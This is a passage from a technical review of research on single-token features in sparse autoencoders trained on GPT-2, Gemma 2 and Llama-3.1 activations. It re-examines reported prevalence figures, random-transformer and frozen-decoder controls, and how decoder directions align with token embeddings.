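|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.011% | manhattan, MANHATTAN |
| triangle | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.009% | triangles, Triangle, triangular |
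| follow | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.021% | Follow, follows, followed, following |
| Egyptian | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.015% | Egypt, Egyptians, egyptian |

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features make up 1.48 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 0.47 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, and conclude that they become rarer as models grow. However, they divide the count from all layers by the width of one layer's SAE. In GPT-2 small, the 364 single-token features come from twelve layers with 294,912 features in total, so the actual share is 0.12 per cent. The table below applies the same correction to the other models and adds the results of the detector that uses only weights.

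| Language model | Reported prevalence | Count this implies | Share of all features | Count by weights | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.48% | 364 | 0.12% | 220 (layer 0 only) | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47% | about 77 | 0.018% | 2,626 | 0.62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14% | about 23 | 0.003% | 3,759 | 0.55% |

Between the two Gemma 2 models, the reported prevalence falls by more than two-thirds, but the share found using the weights falls only from 0.62 to 0.55 per cent. The weight-based detector can select at most 1 per cent of a layer's features, so its results could understate a real decline. Still, in Gemma 2 9B it finds over 160 times as many features as the activation criteria do.

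The thresholds affect the count nearly as much. In GPT-2 small, a gap ratio of 0.4 and a purity of 0.7 leave 148 features. Lowering these to 0.2 and 0.5 and dropping the leading-space rule gives 7,171, or 48 times as many. The leading-space rule alone cuts the count from 4,227 to 364, so more than nine in ten of the features that pass the main numerical thresholds have a top token without a leading space. Many of these tokens are presumably word fragments or punctuation. Their features are as closely tied to one token as a feature for "Manhattan" is, so 4,227 (1.4 per cent of all features) is arguably the better count of features that track single tokens.

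The count of 364 also depends on an older export of Neuronpedia's data, which listed twenty top tokens per feature. When Cho and colleagues exported the lists again, with ten tokens per feature, the same thresholds gave a count of 164.

In the layer 8 SAE that Dooms and Wilhelm also studied, Cho and colleagues find one single-token feature among 24,576, whereas hand labelling identified nine among the first 21. Cho and colleagues' criteria can reject features that look obviously single-token to a reader. The leading-space rule would exclude a feature for "Ste", and the gap ratio could exclude one that is about equally active on every "told".

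### Why layer 0 stands out

Of the 364 single-token features in GPT-2 small, 331 are in layer 0, 17 are in layer 1, and no later layer has more than four. Cho and colleagues take this as support for the idea that layer 0 encodes token identity before attention brings in context. But the input to the layer 0 res-jb SAE is the residual stream before the first block, as Bloom confirms in the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, so none of its features can respond to context. A concentration of single-token features in layer 0 is therefore almost guaranteed, and we can learn little from it about what GPT-2 computes.

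The low count in layer 0 is more surprising. About 80 per cent of that SAE's features (some 19,700) are ever active, and fewer than 2 per cent of these meet the criteria, although they have only tokens and positions to represent. This is partly because an average of 12 features are active at each position. If rare tokens activate as many features as common ones, each of the 19,700 features is active on an average of about 31 of the 50,257 tokens. The strictness of the criteria may explain the rest.

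Gemma Scope reads the residual stream after each block, so its layer 0 corresponds to layer 1 in res-jb. Without the raw embeddings, GPT-2 small has 33 single-token features, or 0.13 per cent by the survey's method of calculating prevalence. The prevalences from the smallest model to the largest are then 0.13, 0.47 and 0.14 per cent, so they no longer decline steadily with size.

Cho and colleagues report an even steeper decline within layer 0, from 1.35 per cent in GPT-2 small to 0.50 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.01 in Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-2 small figure comes from activations, but the Gemma 2 2B figure matches the 82 features that the weight-based detector finds. Measured by weights, layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B has 76 such features, or 0.46 per cent, so the share hardly declines between the two Gemma models.

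The mixture of detectors also affects the comparison of layers. Cho and colleagues report that GPT-2's features are concentrated in layer 0, while Gemma 2 2B's are spread much more evenly, with no layer having more than 6 per cent of the total. But they counted the GPT-2 features by activations and the Gemma features by weights. Layers 1 to 3 of Gemma each have 149 to 157 features, close to the maximum of about 164, so the detector itself makes the distribution more even.

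### Wider dictionaries

Dooms and Wilhelm counted how many isolated tokens strongly activate each feature in SAEs of different widths that Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In small SAEs, few features were specific to one token or a handful, but features became specific to fewer tokens as the SAEs grew. Bricken and colleagues saw single-token features in their smallest dictionary and token-in-context features in larger ones. The two findings may be compatible, though they seem to conflict, because features for "P" and for "P in a certain context" would both look specific to one token in a test with isolated tokens. As a dictionary grows, features may first narrow to a single token, and later to that token in a particular context.

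Cho and colleagues report that the share of features in GPT-2 small that are active on a single token rises from 0.8 per cent in SAEs four times as wide as the residual stream to 1.48 per cent in SAEs 32 times as wide, roughly in proportion to the width raised to the power 0.3. The number of single-token features would then grow about fifteenfold while the dictionary grows eightfold. The trend is hard to check because they don't name the narrower SAEs. The 1.48 per cent figure is again the count from all twelve layers divided by the width of one layer's SAE, whereas Bloom's set of SAEs of varied widths covers only layer 8.

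### Which words have their own feature

In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, 66.5 per cent of single-token features are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, compared with 26.7 per cent of the other features. Cho and colleagues call this range a "Goldilocks zone" and suggest that its tokens are common enough to warrant their own features but not so common that the model can rely on context instead.

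The upper limit of this zone nearly disappears when one divides the number of features by the number of tokens in each frequency range. The 1,000 most common tokens have about 19 of the 331 features (5.7 per cent), or 1.9 per 100 tokens. The next 9,000 tokens have about 220, or 2.4 per 100. With only 19 features in the first group, this difference could easily be due to chance. The leading-space rule also excludes punctuation and many fragments, which are frequent among the most common tokens. The most common words may therefore be at least as likely to have their own feature as words of medium frequency.

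Rare tokens have far fewer features, about 0.2 per 100 tokens, but the method makes those features hard to detect. Neuronpedia draws its GPT-2 examples from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A word and its variants must fill 12 of the 20 slots for a feature to reach a purity of 0.6. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which frequency is inversely proportional to rank, tokens beyond about rank 23,000 appear fewer than 12 times in that text. Features for more than half of the vocabulary could then hardly reach a purity of 0.6 unless other forms of the same word filled some of the slots.

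The mix of word types also varies with the sample. In GPT-2 small, 138 of the 364 features (38 per cent) are for proper nouns and 22 are for function words. In a sample of 26,594 features from all six models, 8.4 per cent are for proper nouns and 52 per cent are for content nouns.

### The 46-fold gap

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features are 46 times as prevalent in Gemma Scope (Gemma 2 9B) as in Llama Scope (Llama-3.1-8B). The ratio appears to come from only 23 features in Gemma Scope and one in Llama Scope. Gemma Scope's prevalence of 0.14 per cent corresponds to 23 of 16,384 features, which is exactly 46 times one in 32,768, the width of a Llama Scope SAE. If two Llama Scope features had met the activation criteria instead of one, the ratio would have been 23.

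An earlier abstract of the survey, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, reports the 46-fold gap for layer 0, which doesn't fit the later numbers. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B, 0.01 per cent of features are single-token. That is one or two features, and at most four times the prevalence of a single such feature in Llama Scope.

Almost no features in Llama Scope meet the activation criteria because their gap ratios are low. Cho and colleagues attribute the low ratios to the conversion from top-k to JumpReLU. But as He and colleagues describe the conversion, activations above the new threshold keep their values and the rest become zero. The gap ratio depends on a feature's two highest activations, which are the least likely to fall below a threshold. He and colleagues also rescale the activations, but multiplying all of a feature's activations by the same constant doesn't change the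 ratio. The conversion can add activations where a feature had narrowly missed the top k, though these would rarely be among its highest. The conversion is therefore unlikely to explain the low gap ratios by itself.

Differences in the stored examples are another possible cause. For the DeepSeek model, Neuronpedia takes its examples from a dataset of mathematical reasoning, where a word like "Manhattan" would rarely appear, whereas the GPT-2 examples come from general web text. The gap ratio would also differ if some lists repeated tokens and others included each token only once. Running both collections on the same text and building the lists the same way would separate these effects from any difference between the SAEs.

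The weight-based detector avoids the problem with stored examples. It finds 2,872 single-token features in Llama Scope, or 0.27 per cent of all its features, compared with 0.55 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. This shrinks the gap between the two from 46-fold to twofold.

The twofold gap comes entirely from later layers. In the first six layers, the detector selects 0.88 per cent of features in Llama Scope and 0.77 per cent in Gemma Scope, both near the detector's limit. After that, the Llama Scope counts drop to a few dozen per layer and end at a single feature in the last layer. In Gemma 2 9B they fall more slowly and then rise again, to 141 in the last layer. This is probably because Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, which let the detector find late features that raise a token's logit. It would miss such features in Llama-3.1-8B, because it doesn't examine that model's separate unembedding matrix.

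## Why training produces token features: the frequency argument and random controls

An SAE might have many token features because the language model tracks tokens, or because token features are an efficient way to reconstruct activations, whatever the model does with them. Dooms and Wilhelm argue for the second explanation, on the grounds that some pieces of text recur more often than others. If they are right, an SAE should also learn token features from the activations of an untrained language model.

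### Short sequences dominate the loss

The activation at a position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. The first token after the marker that opens a text has only that marker before it, so the SAE receives the same vector every time a passage starts with "The". The number of possible activations grows rapidly with each further token, but real text uses very few of them. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. If all pairs were equally common, each would make up one in 2.5 billion, so a pair that makes up one in a thousand is 2.5 million times as frequent as this baseline. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, Dooms and Wilhelm found many short sequences over a million times as frequent as the baseline.

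Training minimises the average squared error over all positions, so a vector that recurs a million times counts a million times as much as one that occurs once. Long contexts hardly ever repeat exactly, so this imbalance matters in the middle of a passage only if the last few tokens largely determine the activation there. Dooms and Wilhelm found that they do. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens alone generally approximated the full activation well at every layer. In Gemma 2B, for more than 20 per cent of prompts, the final activation was closer to the activation of the last token on its own, or of a near-identical token, than to that of any other token in the 256,000-token vocabulary. The Gemma result is more convincing because activations from the same layer often share a large common component, which makes any two of them look similar.

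As expected, in the res-jb SAEs for layers 5, 8 and 11, the reconstruction error for single tokens falls as their frequency rises, and common tokens activate fewer features. The trend is weaker for pairs of tokens. This is only a correlation, and common tokens could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, such as the length of their vectors.

### One active feature instead of several

Frequency explains why an SAE reconstructs common tokens well, but the limit on active features explains why it has a separate feature for each. Suppose the activation for "Paris" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of length one, which stand for a city, for France and for a capitalised word. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs three active features to reconstruct "Paris", while an SAE with a "Paris" feature needs only that one, with an activation of √3, or about 1.73.

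Both reconstructions are perfect, but every common sparsity rule favors the second. Under top-k, the second leaves two more places for features that describe the context. A penalty on the number of active features falls from 3 to 1, and a penalty on the sum of activations falls from 3 to 1.73. This is true even if the language model uses only the three attributes.

With ten values for each of three attributes, 30 attribute features can represent 1,000 words, which would need 1,000 features if each word had its own. But the training loss doesn't penalize dictionary size. The experimenter sets the width in advance, and training can then use all of it to reduce the number of active features. This fits the finding that features respond to fewer and fewer tokens as SAEs get wider. Reducing the number of active features also leads to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part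 of a general one's direction.

### Which words get a feature

A dictionary with fewer features than tokens can't have a feature for every token. Adding a feature reduces the loss by roughly its frequency times the error it removes on each occurrence. The table applies this to a hypothetical middle-layer SAE that can have one active feature per position. Every activation has a squared length of 1, so a perfect feature would remove an error of 1 each time.

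| Possible feature | Occurrences per million tokens | Error saved each time | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every "the" | 50,000 | 0.3 | 15,000 |
| "the" in one of five contexts | 10,000 for each context | 0.9 | 9,000 for each context |
| "because" | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 |
| "Manhattan" | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| "jam", "chutney" or "marmalade" | 12 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| "marmalade" | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A general feature for "the" saves only 0.3 each time because, by this layer, the activation for "the" varies a lot with context. If the dictionary has room for only one feature, the general "the" is still best. With room for four, four context features save 36,000, while the general feature and three context features save 33,000. With room for eight, the best dictionary has five context features for "the" and one feature each for "because", "Manhattan" and the group of preserves.

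Only "because" and "Manhattan" now have a single-token feature, one that is active on every occurrence of the word and on nothing else. "Marmalade" is too rare to have its own feature, so it shares one with similar words, as Dooms and Wilhelm describe for less common tokens. "The" is so common that it has five features, and with those in place a general feature for "the" saves nothing.

Very common words lose their single feature only where context changes their activations. In layer 0 of res-jb, there is no context yet, so a single direction could remove most of the reconstruction error on every "the". The most common tokens are about as likely to have a single-token feature there as tokens of medium frequency. The result also depends on the number of active features. With two per position, the SAE could combine a general "the" feature with context features that many words share. The example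 also assumes that training finds the best dictionary, which it may not.

### A test with known features

Nobody knows which features an SAE should find in real activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present in each data point. They trained top-k, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on it. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their features in nested groups. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data.

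In the more realistic version, some directions were about 20,000 times as frequent as others. All four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and top-k recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all of the recovered directions were among the most frequent. The directions all had the same length and the same distribution of strengths, so this result supports the frequency argument much more directly than the correlation in res-jb does. It also explains how an SAE can reconstruct well while missing most features, since the most common 8 per cent of directions account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences at the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used.

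Frequency can't be the only problem, because three of the four types of autoencoder also failed when all directions were equally common. In that setting, BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any of its decoder directions. Top-k recovered 99.9 per cent of the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its stricter limit on active features, but they saw no similar advantage on real activations.

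They also argue that real data would be harder because real features are correlated. But real data should be easier in another respect, because 20 random directions in 100 dimensions interfere with one another more than 160 do in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The 7 to 9 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate the share of features that SAEs recover from language models.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

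A more direct way to separate the statistics of text from what a model has learned is to train SAEs on a transformer with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
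- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the token's embedding at every position.

For each version, they trained top-k SAEs at various depths, with 32 active features and 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and measured how well a language model could explain them. They had a model write an explanation of each feature from text that activated it, then had a model use the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other text activated the feature.

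In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as models grew. This trend helps reconcile the result with that of Bricken and colleagues, who in 2023 found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer.

Many features of the random models are easy to explain, even though these models have no trained weights. In them, "Paris" always enters as the same vector. The control has trained weights, but "Paris" enters as a different vector each time, and its features are almost impossible to explain. Consistent token vectors are therefore enough for good scores. The control doesn't show that trained weights contribute nothing, since a trained model can't work normally when its input is noise.

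Token identity survives random layers partly because the residual stream carries each embedding forward. Multiplying by a random matrix doesn't destroy token identity either. If an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse and the columns of $D$ are directions, then $Wx = (WD)z$, which has new directions but the same sparse $z$. In experiments on artificial data and word vectors, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLP layers can make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more.

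*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports similar evidence from a search for features in the raw coordinates of transformers, without an SAE. Random versions of Qwen 3.5 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B still had weak signals, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that pass through the random weights. The search found no coherent features in any of them, though. So a random network contains information about token identity, but it may take an SAE to turn that information into separate features.

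### What token entropy adds

Heap and colleagues had expected random transformers to have simpler features, so they also measured how each feature's activation is distributed over tokens. They took the passages that activate a feature most strongly, added up its activation on each vocabulary token, and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. A single-token feature has low entropy.

In trained models, the average entropy rises with depth. In the random ones it tends to be lower, and the features don't become more complex in later layers. The examples from the 6.9-billion-parameter model show the same pattern. Heap and colleagues print three features for each random version, and each of the nine has its strongest activations on a single token, such as "trainers", "small", "Stark" or, for a feature from layer 24, "tasks". The three examples from the trained model include a layer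 0 feature for "Security", but also a layer 8 feature for economic development and a layer 12 feature for punctuation and fragments of code.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gives the likely reason for the similar scores: single-token features are the easiest to explain, because "active on this token" is a simple hypothesis to test. This mostly fits the data, in which features from random models tend to score better when their entropy is lower. Only the trained model also has features that are active on many different tokens and still have good explanations, but an average over 100 features hides them.

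Entropy is a crude measure of complexity, though, because it doesn't separate token-in-context features from single-token ones. Trained models may therefore differ from random ones even among features that look single-token by this measure.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the opposite control, using three baselines in which the language model is trained but part of the SAE stays random. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move but keeps its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The frozen encoder keeps random encoder directions, so training can adjust a feature's threshold and decoder direction but not the direction that activates it.

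The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and 160 active at a time. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as a text's language or sentiment. Causal editing swaps feature activations between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and measures whether one fact about the city changes while others stay the same.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
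|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also came close to the fully trained one on automatic explanations, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. But their summary figures use the best baseline for each measure (the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing), and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models, two SAE types and five versions of the baselines, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

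The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A cosine limit of 0.8 fixes 64 per cent of a direction's squared length and leaves 36 per cent for training to set. A soft-frozen direction can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a token embedding, well above both the best chance match in Gemma 2 2B, around 0.09, and the threshold of 0.2 in Cho and colleagues' weight-based detector. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature, but a much weaker match may be enough for the benchmarks. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable cosine to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

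The fully frozen decoder is the stronger evidence, because it loses only 0.03 on probing even though its directions stay fixed during training. Part of the reason may be that probing selects the best of 73,728 features, and some will track a concept by chance. The tests may also be too weak to show a difference. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that the measures in SAEBench, the source of the probing test, are noisy and poor at distinguishing between SAEs at different stages of training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

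When the decoder is frozen at random values, the encoder can still learn, so a feature can become active on a single token while its decoder direction remains random. A feature's activity on "Paris" is therefore not evidence that its decoder direction resembles the embedding of "Paris".

### What separates trained from random networks

Token features alone don't show that a language model has learned a computation, because SAEs also find them in models with random weights. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random one-layer transformer in 2023, they found many single-token features, for tokens such as "span" and "nature". They couldn't make much sense of the remaining features, and concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the distribution of tokens does. Heap and colleagues also found token features in random models. Neither control shows that SAEs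 find only token features, and Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a test that separates the two cases. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, identical except for their random starting weights, and checked whether each feature in one SAE had a counterpart in the others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. When they did the same on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic explanations could still score well.

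Token features in a random network are probably unstable, even though the tokens are the same each time, because the SAEs have too few features to give each token its own. GPT-2 has about three times as many tokens as these SAEs have features. Among tokens of similar frequency, giving any one a feature would reduce the error by almost the same amount, so the starting weights may determine which tokens get their own feature and which share one. Stability is therefore useful for judging a whole dictionary but doesn't distinguish token features from other features. In the trained GPT-2, many stable features are for single words, while 39 per cent of the explanations of unstable features mention substrings, against 11 per cent for stable ones.

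Causal tests instead measure whether the model's predictions depend on a feature. They require a trained model, since a random one makes no useful predictions to disturb. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features from the reconstruction and, separately, sets of unstable features. The unstable sets were four times as large because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features damaged next-token prediction much more.

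A causal test still needs a random baseline. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports 328 features in one SAE with a causal effect above a set threshold. Replacing the decoder with random directions lowered the count to 225. Using a random encoder instead raised it to 3,040, because nearly every feature was then active.

The size of the intervention matters too. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared the rarest tenth of a trained SAE's features with equally rare features from a random dictionary by setting one feature at a time to zero. The trained features had about 0.7 times the effect of the random ones on the model's predictions. Per unit of change to the residual stream, however, the trained features had about 1.7 times the effect.

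## Comparing decoder directions with the vocabulary

Unlike a frozen random decoder, an ordinary SAE's decoder is trained, so the decoder direction of a feature for "Paris" can end up close to the token's embedding. Cho and colleagues measured how close such directions are to token embeddings in GPT-2 small.

### Single-token features in GPT-2 small

For features that passed the activation criteria, the decoder direction has an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of the token that activates the feature most. For other features, the average is 0.39. Both averages are far above the chance level of about zero. A cosine of 0.67 means that about 45 per cent of the decoder direction's squared length lies along the token's embedding, and a cosine of 0.39 means that about 15 per cent does.

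Most of these features (331 of 364) come from layer 0, where the SAE reconstructs only token embeddings and position vectors. To do that, it almost certainly needs decoder directions that resemble embeddings, so the resemblance is less surprising than the fact that the average isn't closer to 1.

One reason is the decoder bias, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction. Bloom initialised it at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and found that it was still fairly close to that point in some trained SAEs. The bias therefore supplies much of what the embeddings have in common, leaving the features to supply the rest. Going by Luisto's average cosine of 0.27 between token embeddings, the common part is about 27 per cent of a typical embedding's squared length. Without that part, even a perfect feature for "Manhattan" would have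 a cosine of about 0.85 with the token's embedding. A feature that covers "follow", "follows" and "followed" must also point somewhere between their embeddings.

Cho and colleagues also applied the logit lens. For 89 per cent of single-token features, the token that activates the feature most is also the token whose logit the decoder direction raises most. The same is true of 12 per cent of other features. They conclude that single-token features connect the embedding with the unembedding. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, so the logit lens result is mostly the same evidence as the cosine similarity.

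In GPT-2, multiplying a token's embedding by the unembedding nearly always gives that same token the highest score. This is a poor prediction of the next token, because "Manhattan" rarely follows "Manhattan". A layer 0 feature could therefore pass the logit-lens test even if it only represented the current token.

### What the clustering measures

Cho and colleagues report that the decoder directions of single-token features in layer 0 cluster 4.7 times more tightly than those of other features. The figure is the ratio of two average cosines, 0.103 and 0.022, so the directions in both sets are nearly perpendicular to one another.

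An average cosine above zero means that the directions share a component. For $n$ unit vectors, it determines the length of their mean:

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i \right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\text{sim}(F)$$

The mean vector has a length of about 0.33 for the single-token features and 0.15 for the others. Subtracting each set's mean from its members reduces the average cosine to about zero in both sets. The ratio of 4.7 therefore measures a shared offset and doesn't show that single-token features form tight groups.

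The token embeddings are an obvious source of this offset, since they share a component too. *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* (Nanda, 2023) also found an average cosine close to 0.3 between them. Suppose each decoder direction is the sum of its token's embedding, scaled to match the cosines of 0.67 and 0.39, and a remainder unrelated to other features. The average cosine would then be 0.67² × 0.27, or 0.12, between two single-token features and 0.39² × 0.27, or 0.04, between two other features. Both estimates exceed the observed values, so the shared component is more than large enough to produce the clustering. The observed values are probably lower because the decoder bias already supplies part of that component.

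This estimate gives a ratio of 3, not 4.7, so something else may contribute, possibly the rule that a single-token feature's top token must begin with a space. Adding that rule while keeping the other thresholds the same raises the ratio from 3.4 to 4.7. The embeddings of tokens that begin with a space probably have something in common, and Cho and colleagues apply the rule to only one of the two groups. The ratio also depends on the comparison group. It is 7.5 against a narrower set of features with clearly mixed tokens, using ten-token lists.

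Nanda gives GPT-Neo, an open model of similar size, as an extreme example of a common component. The average cosine between its token embeddings is above 0.9 because they all contain the same large vector. An SAE that copied those embeddings would seem extremely clustered, although the shared vector doesn't distinguish one token from another.

However, most of the match with individual tokens must be specific to the token rather than come from the common component. A typical embedding has a cosine of 0.52 with the mean embedding, so even if the single-token features' entire offset pointed towards that mean, it would contribute only about 0.17 of their 0.67. For the other features, it would contribute 0.08 of the 0.39. This conclusion assumes that the comparison group also comes mainly from layer 0, which Cho and colleagues don't specify.

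The estimated dimensions, about 60 for the single-token features and 118 for the others, come from a method that Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004. It uses the distances from each direction to its ten nearest neighbours in the same group. In a space of $D$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^D$. When $D$ is large, the tenth neighbour is therefore hardly farther away than the first. If $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th neighbour, the estimate is

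$$\hat{D} = \left[\frac{1}{9n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{9}\ln\frac{r_{10}(d_i)}{r_j(d_i)}\right]^{-1}$$

The estimated number of dimensions is too low when a space has many dimensions and there are few points. Under the normal approximation used for the chance level of the nearest-token score, the estimate would be about 130 for 331 random directions in 768 dimensions and about 180 for 24,000, although both sets fill the whole space. The difference in group size could therefore explain part of the gap between 60 and 118. The figures for later layers are even less reliable. Cho and colleagues report 31 dimensions for single-token features in the last layer of GPT-2 small, but they found no such features there using their own activation criteria.

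### Ordinary autoencoders that score at chance

The average of 0.67 seems to conflict with results from Zhang and colleagues, who trained ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small as a comparison for their own method. Most features in those SAEs have nearest-token scores of 0.1 to 0.2, about what chance produces, and none reaches 0.8.

The difference between the two studies' measures makes the conflict worse. The nearest-token score is a maximum over the vocabulary, so it can't be lower than the cosine with the token that activates the feature most. Cho and colleagues' other features average 0.39 on that cosine, so their nearest-token scores must average at least 0.39. The conflict must therefore come from differences in the features or the SAEs.

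| | Cho and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features measured | 364 single-token features and a comparison group | all features in each dictionary |
| Input to layer 0 SAE | residual stream before the first block | residual stream after the first block |
| Training text | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText | at most 6.4 million tokens of WikiText-103, in up to 20 passes |
| Features per SAE | 24,576 | 50,257 |
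| Active features per position | 12 on average in layer 0 | at most 32 |

The most important difference is probably where the SAEs read the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues' layer 0 corresponds to layer 1 in the res-jb SAEs that Cho and colleagues used, so Zhang and colleagues have no counterpart to res-jb layer 0, which supplies 91 per cent of the single-token features.

The dictionaries before and after the first block also have little in common. Cho and colleagues measured a subspace alignment of 0.26 between layers 0 and 1, barely above the 0.2 expected of random subspaces, but more than 0.9 between later adjacent layers. About 87 per cent of layer 0 features have no counterpart in layer 1 with a cosine of at least 0.3. Copying the raw embedding may be much less useful to an SAE once the first block has added its output.

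Other models can have close matches after a block, though. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the 1 per cent of features that Cho and colleagues select by weights have a median cosine of 0.65 with their token's embedding. In one of Zhang and colleagues' dictionaries, 1 per cent would be about 500 features, which would barely show in a histogram of 50,257 scores. A score of 0.65 is also below Zhang and colleagues' cutoff of 0.8. Their result therefore describes the typical feature and doesn't rule out a small group of well-aligned ones.

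Some of the scores near 0.15 may also belong to features that training never changed. As Bloom points out, a feature that is never active receives no gradient. It can therefore keep its random starting direction, which would give it a nearest-token score at chance level. About 20 per cent of the features in Bloom's layer 0 SAE are never active. Zhang and colleagues use twice as many features and much less text, and their loss has no term to revive inactive features. They don't report how many features are ever active, so inactive features could make up a large part of the peak.

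Dictionary width should have the opposite effect, because features usually become more specific to tokens as dictionaries grow. The number of active features could lower the scores, since an embedding spread evenly over 32 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.18 with each. Computing nearest-token scores for the active features of res-jb from layer 1 onwards would show how much of the conflict comes from layer 0. Until someone does this, the 0.67 is best understood as a result about SAEs trained on raw embeddings rather than as typical of features inside GPT-2.

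### Input tokens and output tokens

Liu and Deng applied both of their projections to Llama-3.1-8B and to Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The Gemma models have tied embeddings, but Llama's are untied, so its results can show whether a feature matches a token as input or as output. On either side, they count a feature as semantic if it passes three tests, on spelling, embeddings and entropy.

"Token-coherent" is a better name because the tokens can share letters without sharing a meaning. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B passes the test with tokens such as "Ex", "exh" and "EXC". Another raises the logits of words for "your" in several languages.

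A feature can be token-coherent without being close to any single token. A decoder direction that has a cosine of 0.2 with each of ten forms of a word could put all ten at the top of its list, because the best match expected by chance in Gemma 2 9B is only about 0.075. A dictionary can therefore have many token-coherent features and still have low nearest-token scores.

In both Gemma models, the share of token-coherent decoder directions is high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises again near the output. The encoder directions follow a similar U-shape. This is expected with tied embeddings, because both projections use the same matrix and Gemma Scope's encoder and decoder directions are fairly similar.

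In Llama, almost no decoder directions are token-coherent in the first layers, but the share rises to more than half in the last layer. The share of token-coherent encoder directions starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. The two shares cross at layer 11, where both are below 1 per cent. Liu and Deng conclude that early features recognise input tokens and late features predict output tokens.

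The two arms of the U in Gemma probably have the same explanation. Because there is only one matrix to compare against, an early feature for the current token looks like a late feature for the next token. Cho and colleagues' weight-based counts support this, since they rise again in the late layers of Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama's. Their detector finds only one feature in Llama's last layer, whereas Liu and Deng find that more than half of that layer's decoder directions are token-coherent when compared with the unembedding.

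Liu and Deng also suggest that untied embeddings cause the SAE to devote its features to one side or the other. Three models are too few to establish this, especially since the Gemma and Llama SAEs also differ in width and training. Llama's curve would also be U-shaped if it counted features that are token-coherent on either side, so the models may differ less than they appear to.

### How firm the pass rates are

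The table shows the percentage of features that pass all three tests as Liu and Deng's thresholds change, averaged over layers, for both projections and all three models. The last column is the lowest rank correlation between the pattern across layers at any setting and the pattern at the median.

| Projection | Model | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Lowest correlation |
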